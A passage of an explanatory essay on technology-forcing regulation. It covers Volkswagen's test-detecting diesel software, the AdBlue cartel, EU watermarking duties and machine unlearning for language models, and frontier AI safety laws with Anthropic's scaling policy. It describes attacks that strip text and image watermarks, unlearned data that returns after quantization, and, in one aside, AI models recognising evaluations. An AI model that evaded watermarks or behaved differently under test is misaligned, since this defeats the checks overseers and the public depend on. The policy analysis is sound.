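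According to the Cry Wolf Project, the 1995 review includes multiple rules that were far cheaper than opponents had predicted. The project's summary names two, cotton dust and vinyl chloride, and does not mention lead.

The review's eight cases were not a random sample. To save money, the Office of Technology Assessment used existing studies for vinyl chloride, cotton dust and ethylene oxide, and it called the first two "classic cases". The industries met the limit in all three. It commissioned new research on the other five rules, including two that it picked more or less at random. Those two turned out less well. One allowed factories to use a new safety device on metal presses, but hardly any did, because an outside organisation had to certify the equipment and no organisation wanted the legal risk. The other, on platforms for cleaning tall buildings, saved much less money than expected.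 Neither rule was technology-forcing, and eight cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that researchers had already written up the successes.

Predictions made during a fight over a rule are also poor evidence of whether it can be met. The plastics industry was wrong to say that 1 ppm was impossible, as car makers had been about exhaust limits. But smelters that doubted they could meet the lead limit were largely right, so companies are not always bluffing. Supporters of a mandate can be just as unreliable. The owners of cellulosic plants had an interest in a high requirement, because it would create demand for their fuel, and they predicted significant production in 2011 but made none.

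Evidence from working equipment is more useful than either side's forecasts. In 1974 OSHA had Goodrich's readings, which showed exposure falling by about two-thirds in months. The EPA based its 2012 fuel estimate on the dates when plant owners said they would start production. Government energy forecasters more cautiously assumed that new commercial plants would run at a quarter of capacity in their first year. For 2011 they had predicted 3.9 million gallons and the EPA had predicted 6.6 million, and both figures were too high.

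## Diesel engines: software that cheated tests and a cartel that held cleaning to the legal limit

Vehicle emissions are harder to check than gallons of fuel or the air in a factory, because officials cannot follow every vehicle on the road. They test a few in a laboratory. By the 1990s diesel engines had computers that could keep emissions low during the test and let them rise afterwards. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines settled charges that they had done this, and in 2015 Volkswagen admitted doing it.

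In 2021 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition law, fined Volkswagen and BMW for agreeing with Daimler, the maker of Mercedes cars, not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. Their agreement is the plainest evidence so far for the weak version of the cap claim.

### How an engine recognises a test

In an official test, the car runs on rollers and follows a set pattern of speeds. The main American test lasts 31 minutes and covers 11 miles at an average of 21 mph, according to *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues. Regulators publish the pattern so that every company faces the same test and anyone can repeat it. Publishing it also tells engineers exactly what software would need to detect to recognize a test, and the engine's computer already measures speed, temperature and accelerator position.

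Volkswagen's software for the European test had two modes. The clean mode sent more exhaust back into the cylinders, which reduces nitrogen oxides. The English High Court's *Crossley & Ors v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft & Ors* (2020) lists the conditions for using it:

- When the engine started, the oil and the outside air had to be between about 18°C and 32°C, with similar ranges for the fuel and coolant.
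- The air pressure had to match an altitude below about 1,000 metres.
- The driver could not press the accelerator beyond a certain point.
- In some models, the distance covered at each moment had to stay close to that in the official test.

If the car failed to meet one of the driving conditions, it switched to the dirtier mode and stayed there until someone restarted it. Many ordinary trips begin in mild weather near sea level, but few keep matching the distance a car covers over time in the official test. Ten minutes into the test, all cars have covered almost exactly the same distance, while a driver held up at traffic lights has covered less.

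Volkswagen had reasons not to leave the clean mode on. Recirculating exhaust produces more soot, which clogs the filter that traps it. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general that the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when American rules required 120,000. The dirtier mode also used less fuel.

The German supplier Bosch made the engine computers, and Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that it also wrote the cheating code, which car makers then switched on. They found a potential defeat device in 406 of the 926 software versions they examined. Many of these were successive versions for similar cars, so the figure does not mean that 44% of diesel cars cheated. They also found a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X.

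### Truck engines in 1998

The seven companies in the 1998 case made 95% of the heavy diesel engines sold in the United States. Their engines met the limits during the EPA's 20-minute test. On the highway, software switched them to a mode that saved fuel but emitted up to three times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) put the number of engines at 1.3 million and their excess emissions in 1998 at 1.3 million tons, or 6% of all nitrogen oxides from American vehicles and industry that year.

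The companies agreed to spend more than $1 billion, mostly to introduce cleaner engines and clean up old ones. The civil penalty was $83.4 million, a record for an environmental case but only about $64 an engine. The companies also agreed to meet limits stricter than the law required by October 2002 and to pass extra tests designed to catch new defeat devices.

The accusations never went to trial. The manufacturers continued to deny polluting illegally and said the EPA had known how their engines behaved, according to Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'*.

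### Volkswagen

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel car engine for stricter American limits. They realised they could not meet the nitrogen oxide limit and still offer a car that enough Americans would buy, so they used software to cheat on the emissions test. The Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* says that the company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, advertising them as "clean diesel". On the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

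Parts began to fail in some cars around 2012, and engineers suspected that the clean mode was straining the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars spent less time in that mode. The new version recognised tests more reliably by checking the angle of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen installed the change in cars already on the road and told regulators and customers that it was an improvement.

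Outsiders exposed the fraud by measuring exhaust on the road. In March 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published results showing that some Volkswagens emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. California and the EPA then questioned the company for about eighteen months, while its employees blamed technical faults. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that 11 million of its diesels worldwide had the cheating software, Scientific American reported.

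The consequences were much more severe than in earlier American cases. The costs in the table include repairs, compensation and buybacks as well as penalties, and the last column shows the cost per vehicle.

| US case | Vehicles or engines | Cost to the companies | Cost per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 1995 | 500,000 Cadillacs | $45 million | $90 |
| Truck engine makers, 1998 | 1.3 million engines | Over $1 billion | About $800 |
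| Volkswagen, 2015 | 590,000 cars | Up to $25 billion | Up to $42,000 |

The Volkswagen total comes from Fortune (2017). If the company had expected to pay anything like $42,000 a car, it would surely have chosen cleaner equipment or left the American diesel market. But when its engineers chose the software, they could expect a far smaller bill, judging by the record, and they probably thought nobody would find out.

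The case also shows that a technology-forcing deadline can lead some companies to cheat rather than invent. Volkswagen's lawyers said its engineers had struggled to meet the European limit in the time available. However, the American engineers' problem was meeting the limit with a car that would sell, not finding a technical way to meet it.

### When is it cheating?

American law defines a defeat device broadly, as one that makes emission controls less effective in conditions a driver could reasonably expect to meet, with exceptions for purposes such as starting the engine and preventing accidents. Many European cars also polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but their makers said the exceptions in European law covered them. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit, and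 emissions averaged more than six times the limit, according to the University of Michigan.

About 1.6 million people brought a case in the High Court in London over cars from several of these companies. They alleged 40 defeat devices, but said only about seven detected the test cycle, as Volkswagen's had (High Court (2026)). In July 2026 the judge rejected most of the allegations. She held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and must be intended to make the emission controls work better during the test than outside it. She found two defeat devices, one in Mercedes cars and one in some older Peugeots and Citroëns.

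Under a broader definition, more devices would have been illegal, including some in each of the main manufacturers' cars. The High Court's own summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), also records that both sides agreed the cars did not have to meet the laboratory limits outside the laboratory. A company could therefore obey the limit and still sell a car that exceeded it on most journeys, provided the car had no prohibited device.

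### An agreement not to clean better

Many larger diesel cars control nitrogen oxides by spraying a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust, a method known as selective catalytic reduction. Using more AdBlue can remove more nitrogen oxides, but the car then needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. On June 25, 2009, BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group agreed to use small tanks in Europe, sized to last 10,000 kilometres. They assumed cars would use an average of 0.8 to 1.0 litres per 1,000 kilometres, so the tanks would hold 8 to 10 litres.

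According to the Commission's summary of its decision, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021, in Polish), the companies knew that more AdBlue would have let various models clean their exhaust beyond the legal requirement in some real driving conditions. They signalled to each other that they would not aim to do better than the standard, and they exchanged details of their tanks and expected AdBlue consumption. The contacts lasted until October 2014, when the companies confirmed that they could not agree on a uniform tank.

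Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge, said the car makers "possessed the technology to reduce harmful emissions beyond what was legally required". Her statement appears in IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers 875 million for restricting competition*, a trade association's copy of the announcement. All three groups admitted taking part. Volkswagen had to pay €502 million and BMW €373 million. The Commission had reduced both fines by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

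These admissions make the case better evidence than the similar American accusations of 1969, which never came to trial.

The decision does not establish how much pollution the agreement caused. The Commission treated the agreement as illegal in itself, so it did not have to show that cars would otherwise have been cleaner. The companies never adopted the small tanks and fitted much larger ones instead. BMW stresses this in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, and adds that it put two tanks in most of its vehicles and combined AdBlue with a second type of catalyst.

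The Commission also chose not to pursue much of the companies' cooperation. In a letter sent the same day (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021), its competition department saw no reason to investigate their joint software for dosing AdBlue or their preparation of common positions on future emissions laws. Companies could lobby together against a stricter limit but could not use those discussions to coordinate the cars they sold.

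### Why the companies needed a cartel

If the legal limit alone had been enough to stop the companies from doing more, they would not have needed to promise each other to stop there. They may have made the agreement because each feared a rival would go further, since a car with cleaner exhaust might have won over some buyers or helped regulators argue for a tighter limit. If so, the limit was a convenient place to stop, but competition could have pushed the companies to clean more than it required. The weak version of the cap claim would then describe what the companies wanted more accurately than what the law alone would have produced.

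But buyers seem to care little about nitrogen oxides, so the competitive pressure may have been weak. The companies also had other reasons to agree on tank sizes, since larger tanks add weight and take up space. They may have worried mainly that a rival would offer longer intervals between refills.

*Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers a different explanation: the companies colluded to make breaking the limit less risky for themselves. In its data on European car sales, tank sizes and on-road emissions from 2007 to 2018, diesel cars emitted three times the limit on average, and more than 70% exceeded it. The average AdBlue tank held 16 litres, about 13 litres less than cars needed to comply on the road.

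Normally a company gains when its rivals spend more on pollution control, because their cars become more expensive or less roomy. It has no commercial reason to encourage them to do less. Alé-Chilet and colleagues show that an agreement to do less makes sense only if it lowers the penalty each company expects:

penalty avoided by cheating together ≥ profit from cheating alone − profit from cheating together

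Suppose a company would earn an extra €100 million by cheating alone but only €60 million if its rivals cheated too. If it still prefers the joint scheme, cheating together must reduce its expected penalty by at least €40 million. There are three ways this could happen:

- Authorities may hesitate to punish a whole industry, and each company's reputation suffers less when others are guilty too.
- A rival that is also cheating is unlikely to report the offence.
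- A small tank looks less suspicious when other cars have small tanks.

To apply this to the real companies, Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimated what buyers would pay for luggage space and what larger tanks would cost. They then used two methods to estimate what tanks the three groups would have chosen without the agreement. One, based on the choices of companies outside the cartel, implied that the whole industry would have complied with the limit. The other assumed that cars would still have exceeded it, but by less. Across these scenarios, they estimated in the draft that collusion lowered the three groups' expected penalties by at least €150–571 million.

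The published version of *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Ale-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the net loss to society at €1.57–5.57 billion. Buyers and manufacturers gained, but the harm from the extra pollution outweighed their gains. Even the lowest estimate is well above the €875 million in fines.

This account fits the way Europe enforced its limits. The EU set the limits, but national authorities approved the cars. Approval in one country was valid in all the others, so a manufacturer could choose which country's authority to use. A German authority might well have hesitated to act against three of the country's most important employers at once. In 1973, American judges had similarly doubted that the EPA would ever shut down the three largest car makers.

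The study cannot test the weak version of the cap claim because its model assumes that no company will do more than the law requires. The Commission objected to an agreement not to clean exhaust more than the standard required. Both accounts could be true if the companies aimed for the limit in the laboratory and ignored it on the road. In that case, the effective cap was the test result, a much weaker requirement than the limit Europeans thought they had.

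### Cheating as a substitute for research

Companies can also exploit a test without a cartel or a defeat device. In 2007 the European Commission proposed cutting carbon dioxide from new cars by 18%, to an average of 130 grams per kilometre, with the limit fully binding from 2015. A company whose cars averaged 146 grams, the industry's level in 2007, would have to pay about €1,280 a car. Almost every company had reached the target on paper before it began to take effect in 2012.

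In *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, Reynaert (2020) compared cars sold between 1998 and 2011. Official emissions fell by 14% after the announcement, and fuel-saving technology appeared to improve twice as fast as before. But using estimates of on-road fuel consumption, he found that only 30% of that acceleration was real and the rest came from gaming the tests. In his simulation, the rule cut actual emissions by 5%.

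Real progress still sped up by roughly 30% on these figures, which counts against the strong version of the cap claim. But companies reached most of the target by improving the number that regulators checked.

Cheating can also weaken the incentive to do research. *Regulatory Compliance in the Automobile Industry* (Guo, Parlane and Ryan, 2025) models two car makers facing a new limit. Each decides how much to spend on research, learns whether the research has succeeded, and then chooses whether to switch on a defeat device. If inspectors find the device, the company must pay a penalty and also meet the limit.

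As a simplified example, suppose compliance costs a single company $50 million if its research succeeds and $200 million if the research fails, and the penalty for cheating is $500 million.

| Expected cost after research | Research succeeds | Research fails |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | $50 million | $200 million |
| Cheat, with a 20% chance of detection | $110 million | $140 million |
| Cheat, with a 30% chance of detection | $165 million | $210 million |

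If cheating is impossible, successful research saves the company $150 million. If cheating has a 20% chance of being detected, the company will cheat when its research fails, at an expected cost of $140 million. Successful research then saves only $90 million, so the company has less reason to invest in it. At a 30% chance of detection, complying costs less than cheating whether or not the research succeeds, so success again saves the full $150 million.

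When two companies compete, however, Guo and colleagues find that tougher enforcement can sometimes reduce research. This can happen when companies whose research has failed cheat some of the time. Stricter enforcement makes them cheat less often, which raises their profits when both have failed. They then lose less by failing, so they invest less in research. This result depends on the details of the model, but it shows that a slightly higher fine does not always lead to more invention.

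### Cleaner trucks and tests on the road

Enacted limits did bring new technology to diesel engines. The EPA's limits for heavy engines, which took effect in stages between 2007 and 2010, cut the permitted soot and nitrogen oxides by about 90% or more. In response, manufacturers fitted new trucks with particulate filters and then, in most cases, catalysts that use AdBlue. Refiners had to remove nearly all the sulphur from diesel fuel to protect this equipment, just as they had supplied unleaded petrol for the first catalytic converters. This is further evidence against the strong version of the cap claim.

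Those are cuts in what engines were allowed to emit, but the truck engines of the 1990s had shown that emissions on the highway could far exceed the official figure. A better test has to cover ordinary driving. Volkswagen's American settlement required the company to test its cars with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed its cheating. In Europe, according to the German car industry association VDA, car makers had to prove from September 2017 that new models met the exhaust limits in everyday driving as well as on laboratory rollers. The gap between laboratory and road emissions of nitrogen oxides has since narrowed.

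An on-road test is harder to cheat because traffic, hills and weather make every trip different, so the engine's computer has no fixed pattern to recognise. (Evaluators of AI models face a similar difficulty when a model recognises a test.) But regulators still have to define which driving conditions count. If they exclude very cold days, a company can save money by cleaning the exhaust less on those days.

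Varied conditions also make the results less precise, so British on-road tests allow trucks and buses to emit 1.5 times the laboratory limit, as DVSA's *Vehicle Market Surveillance Unit* explains. This allowance is reasonable, but manufacturers may come to treat the higher figure as the limit.

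## Laws that ask AI developers to mark output and erase data

Some laws already require AI developers to do things that nobody can yet do well. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires them to mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as artificial, but editing can destroy the mark. EU data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and that right may extend to models trained on the data. The only sure way to remove one person's data from a large model is to retrain it without that data.

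### "As far as this is technically feasible"

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable format, using methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Companies may take account of cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) explains that a robust mark survives both ordinary alterations and deliberate attacks.

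The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, but lawmakers gave systems already on the market until December 2 to comply (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). That grace period is now over. A large company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

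California's wording is bolder. The California Business and Professions Code's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires AI-made images, video and audio to carry a hidden disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". The legislature postponed the law's start from January to August 2026. In September it extended the law to smaller providers but kept the feasibility limit, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million.

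### How a watermark works and how editing weakens it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Often several tokens would do equally well, and the software uses a random number to pick one. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a watermark replaces that number with one calculated from a secret key and the last few words. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices are consistent with it.

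United Nations University describes a simpler kind of watermark, in which the key determines which tokens are on a "green list" at each step and the software makes the model more likely to choose them. Suppose half of all tokens are green at each step, the model picks a green one 65% of the time, and each green list depends on the previous four tokens. If someone changes a fifth of the tokens at random, the detector can check a token properly only if that token and the four before it are unchanged, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%.

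| Marked text | Green tokens expected | Chance that unmarked text has as many |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 130 | About 1 in 75,000 |
| 200 tokens, a fifth changed | 110 | About 1 in 11 |
| 800 tokens, unedited | 520 | Practically zero |
| 800 tokens, a fifth changed | 439 | About 1 in 300 |

The watermark survives editing better in longer texts, but a university could hardly accuse students based on a test that wrongly flags one in 300 human-written essays. The watermark is also weaker when the model has little choice of words, as in computer code or a list of facts. Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove its watermark completely, but a complete rewrite will.

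Rewriting marked text takes little effort. The AI researcher Raschka points out that a model without a watermark could rephrase it, though the quality might suffer somewhat. Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2025), in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, trained language models to paraphrase marked text in ways that hid the mark. The paraphrases evaded every watermark they surveyed, including ones the models had not been trained against.

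To watermark an image, the software makes small changes across the picture that people cannot see but a matching detector can. Kassis and Hengartner (2025), in *UnMarker*, built an attack that disrupts the watermark without access to the detector. After the attack, even the most resistant watermark they tested was detectable in only 43% of images.

### What the EU code settles for

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026, shows companies one way to comply. It asks for two marks on most content: a digitally signed label in the file's data and an invisible watermark. Plain text cannot carry such a label, so it needs only the watermark. Very short text is exempt, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, gives the threshold as 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

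The code lists paraphrasing and repeated translation among the ordinary changes that marks should survive, again only as far as technically feasible. It sets no maximum error rate. Companies test their marks against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. They may restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers, because the results can be misleading. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to research better marks but do not require it.

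### Forcing or following?

Article 50(2) is in effect a technology-following rule. Its text could be read as technology-forcing, since no product yet offers marks that are robust against determined attackers, but the European Commission's guidelines largely rule out that reading. The Commission says that a provider need not use a solution "not yet developed or available on the market", and that the state of the art need not include experimental research.

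Unlike the suspension clause in the 1970 exhaust law, the AI Act's feasibility clause automatically reduces a company's duty for as long as the technology falls short, without requiring the company to show that it tried to improve the technology.

However, the guidelines limit this clause by making feasibility an objective test that does not depend on one company's resources, so a provider cannot plead inability if rivals can buy a working solution. Companies must also update their marks as the state of the art advances. The rule therefore works much like a best-available-technology rule, and a developer that invents a tougher watermark faces the same ratchet effect.

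One part of the code does require something new. Companies that sign must make their watermark detectors work with one another by February 2, 2027, although no standards for this existed when the code came out. The task is fairly modest, because they can comply by building a shared detector or adding a public signal that shows which detector to use.

Without a feasibility clause, the duty to mark output might have been impossible to meet. If marks had to survive any rewriting, no company could legally offer a text generator in Europe. However, lawmakers could have avoided that problem by setting a numerical target, such as a detection rate after specified edits, and raising it over time.

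Although Article 50(2) follows existing technology, it has changed what companies do. Marking had been largely voluntary. Seetharaman and Barnum (2024) reported in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* that OpenAI had had a text watermark ready for about a year without releasing it. In a company survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. A rule that covers every provider removes much of that commercial risk.

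About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the code by the end of July 2026 (European Commission, 2026). In August Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the AI Act. It said it would apply the watermark worldwide at first because it had no lasting way to limit it to one region. Its method is a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024 after testing it on live traffic. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, in *The Ghost in the Text*, fairly calls the move a compliance response, "not a breakthrough in AI detection".

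### Erasing a person from a trained model

Since May 2018, the right to erasure in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has let people demand that an organisation delete their personal data on several grounds, for example if they withdraw the consent it relied on. The organisation normally has a month to respond. The duty to erase has no feasibility clause, so on paper it is stricter than Article 50(2). "Available technology" and cost matter only to a related duty to tell others who hold data that the organisation made public about the request.

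Lawmakers were thinking mainly of records that an organisation can find and delete. A trained model holds no such record for each person. During training, software slightly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, after each batch of examples. Every example affects many weights, and every later adjustment starts from the result. Deleting the original file does not change the weights, and nobody can simply subtract one person's contribution.

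A developer could remove the file and retrain the model from scratch, but for a large model that can take months and cost many millions of dollars. Researchers therefore looked for faster methods, and this field is known as machine unlearning. Cao and Yang introduced the term in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015). In *Making AI Forget You* (2019), Ginart, Guan and colleagues cited the EU's right to erasure as a motive and found ways to delete data from a simple clustering program over 100 times faster than by running it again. That right was only one reason for the work, as researchers have also wanted to remove corrupted data, copyrighted text and dangerous knowledge.

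Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed splitting the training data into separate parts, training a model on each and combining their answers. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model that used it. With ten equal parts, one deletion request requires redoing about a tenth of the training. But ten requests spread at random would affect six or seven parts on average, which removes most of the saving. Splitting the data can also make the combined model less accurate, a serious drawback for language models that improve with more data.

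### Hidden or removed?

For large language models, researchers mostly use approximate methods, which train the finished model a little more so that it stops producing the unwanted material. It is hard to tell whether this training removes the information or only keeps the model from outputting it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used unlearning methods to try to remove a set of facts from a model, then retrained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. The facts were independent, so the model could not infer the second group from the first. It still recovered 88% of its original accuracy, which means most of the information had remained in the weights.

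Erased material can even be recovered by accident. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearning methods designed to keep the rest of the model useful. On average, the models retained 21% of the supposedly erased material before rounding and 83% afterwards. These methods change the weights so little that many can round to the same values they would have had without unlearning.

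Neither experiment rules out a better method, and a developer can still remove a person's data by retraining the model from scratch without it. But a developer that relied on the techniques tested could not honestly promise that the data was gone.

### What regulators have accepted

Regulators have disagreed about whether the right to erasure applies to a model itself. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models do not store personal data, so people can demand erasure only from a system's inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said in *Opinion 28/2024* that authorities must judge each model separately. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, and an authority may order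 a developer to erase an unlawfully trained model.

In practice, authorities have accepted less. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 and demanded, among other things, that people be able to correct or erase false information about themselves. OpenAI replied that correction was technically impossible for the time being, but offered a way to request deletion. The regulator let the service return in April, rather as if the right had a feasibility clause, which it does not. A developer can meet many deletion requests by filtering a person's details out of the answers, which is far easier than changing the model's weights.

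American officials have gone further in at least one case, though under consumer protection law. In a 2021 settlement, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. Because the company had to delete whole models, it didn't have to solve the technical problem of removing particular data from them.

### Why the weaker duty changed more products

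The right to erasure helped start the field of machine unlearning but has led to little unlearning in commercial language models. The marking duty prompted companies to sell a technology that already existed. It contributed more to the spread of text watermarks than to their invention, because most of the key research came before the duty applied.

The marking duty had advantages even with its feasibility clause. It specified the product and the date, and a suitable method was available. An official can also check basic compliance by generating text or an image and running the company's detector on it. Fines alone can hardly explain the change, because the duty is only a few months old, but companies could see that a failure to mark output at all would be easy to prove.

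Erasure from a model is much harder to check. If a chatbot does not reveal someone's address when asked, the address may be gone, or it may still be in the model, where a filter is blocking it or further training could bring it back. A developer that expects regulators to accept a filter has little reason to pay for anything better. The threat of having to delete a whole model could change that, but Everalbum was a small company, and a regulator would find it much harder to order the deletion of a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

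## What AI safety laws and company commitments demand today

Marking and erasure duties apply to ordinary AI products. Newer laws cover only the most powerful models and are meant to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. These laws mostly require a company to write a safety plan, publish it and follow it. None of them sets a level of safety that developers cannot yet reach. The companies' own promises came closer to forcing technology, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both since made theirs depend partly on what competitors do.

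### What "state of the art" means in Europe

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also report serious incidents, provide adequate cybersecurity, and assess and mitigate systemic risks, though the Act doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

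A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, separate from the later one on marking, adds some detail in its chapter on safety and security. A company that signs it defines levels of risk, sets the criteria for which are acceptable, and continues developing or selling a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This could in principle force innovation, because a company without a good enough safeguard would have to invent one or stop. But because the company writes the criteria itself, it has a lot of control over how difficult they are to meet.

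The chapter defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, which goes beyond accepted best practice. This is stricter than the European Commission's guidelines on marking, which let companies disregard experimental research. But the chapter still requires only what somebody has already achieved. When one laboratory publishes a better test, other developers may have to use it too, so the duty works like a best-available-technology rule.

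### Publish a plan and follow it

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law on the safety of frontier models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties for developers: publishing a safety framework, posting a report before releasing a new model, sending the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and reporting critical safety incidents. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework, and they must also follow it.

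According to the bill summary on CalMatters, the framework must describe how the company approaches national and international standards and industry best practices. The company doesn't have to adopt any particular one, so the law doesn't automatically become stricter as practice improves.

Requiring developers to follow their own safety frameworks can penalise those that promise more. Suppose one developer promises to block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons and blocks 97%, while another promises "reasonable measures" and blocks 80%. The first has broken its framework, but the second probably hasn't. A developer can revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

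New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. From January 1, 2027, it will require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act still differs from California's law in giving a new office in the state's financial regulator the power to write rules, which could matter later (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

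California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or similar harm, and required them to be able to shut their models down completely. The ban on unreasonable risk was a performance standard, and it could have forced new technology if a model became dangerous before a suitable safeguard existed. However, the bill gave no measure of unreasonable risk, and courts often judge what is reasonable partly by what others in the industry do. Analysts at the California State Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

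Several leading companies had published safety frameworks before any of these laws required them. The strong version of the cap claim depends on legislators requiring only what companies already do, and for frontier AI that has so far been roughly true.

### Anthropic's promise to wait for safeguards

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model capable enough to help make biological weapons, for example, would need the stricter Level 3 safeguards. Anthropic left Level 4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what they should contain.

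Under its policy, Anthropic could not launch the product until the safeguard was ready, so it would lose sales if the safeguard was late. By contrast, the trigger in California's 1960 smog law let car makers gain by holding a safeguard back. If a delayed launch costs $200 million a month, finishing the safeguard two months sooner is worth $400 million. But persuading the board to relax the policy would save the same amount, and a company can change its own policy far more easily than car makers could change the 1970 exhaust law.

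Anthropic (2026) explains that it wanted the policy to be "an internal forcing function" that would make employees treat safeguards as launch requirements. In October 2024 the company described the Level 3 protections it was building, including classifiers, which are programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It also planned to respond rapidly to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic activated the Level 3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. It credits the policy with making it develop more accurate classifiers, and reports that some other companies have since introduced similar ones.

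That is good, though self-reported, evidence that a conditional promise can speed up work on a safeguard. Anthropic had the safeguards ready when it decided its models needed them, but earlier that month, on May 14, 2025, it had narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders and by insiders working for a state. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that people seeking weapons were more likely to use a jailbreak. The argument is reasonable, but a company that sets its own standard can always change it shortly before having to meet it.

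Anthropic also found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a laboratory trial to learn more, but such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. A less cautious company could have used the same uncertainty as a reason to wait.

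### How the promises changed

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. The table lists some of the main changes recorded in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), with the company's stated reasons.

| Earlier promise | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | Six months, from October 2024 | Frequent deadlines left less time for thorough tests |
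| Leave a fixed safety margin between tested models and the danger threshold | Informal estimates, from October 2024 | The science could not support a precise margin |
| Define the tests for the next safety level before reaching it | Dropped in March 2025 | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| Keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever rivals do | Replaced in February 2026 by company plans, and promises that depend on rivals | If one company paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace |

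Some of the early changes followed small breaches. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted finishing one round of tests three days late and designing the tests in one area without the required safety margin. It judged that the breaches posed minimal risk.

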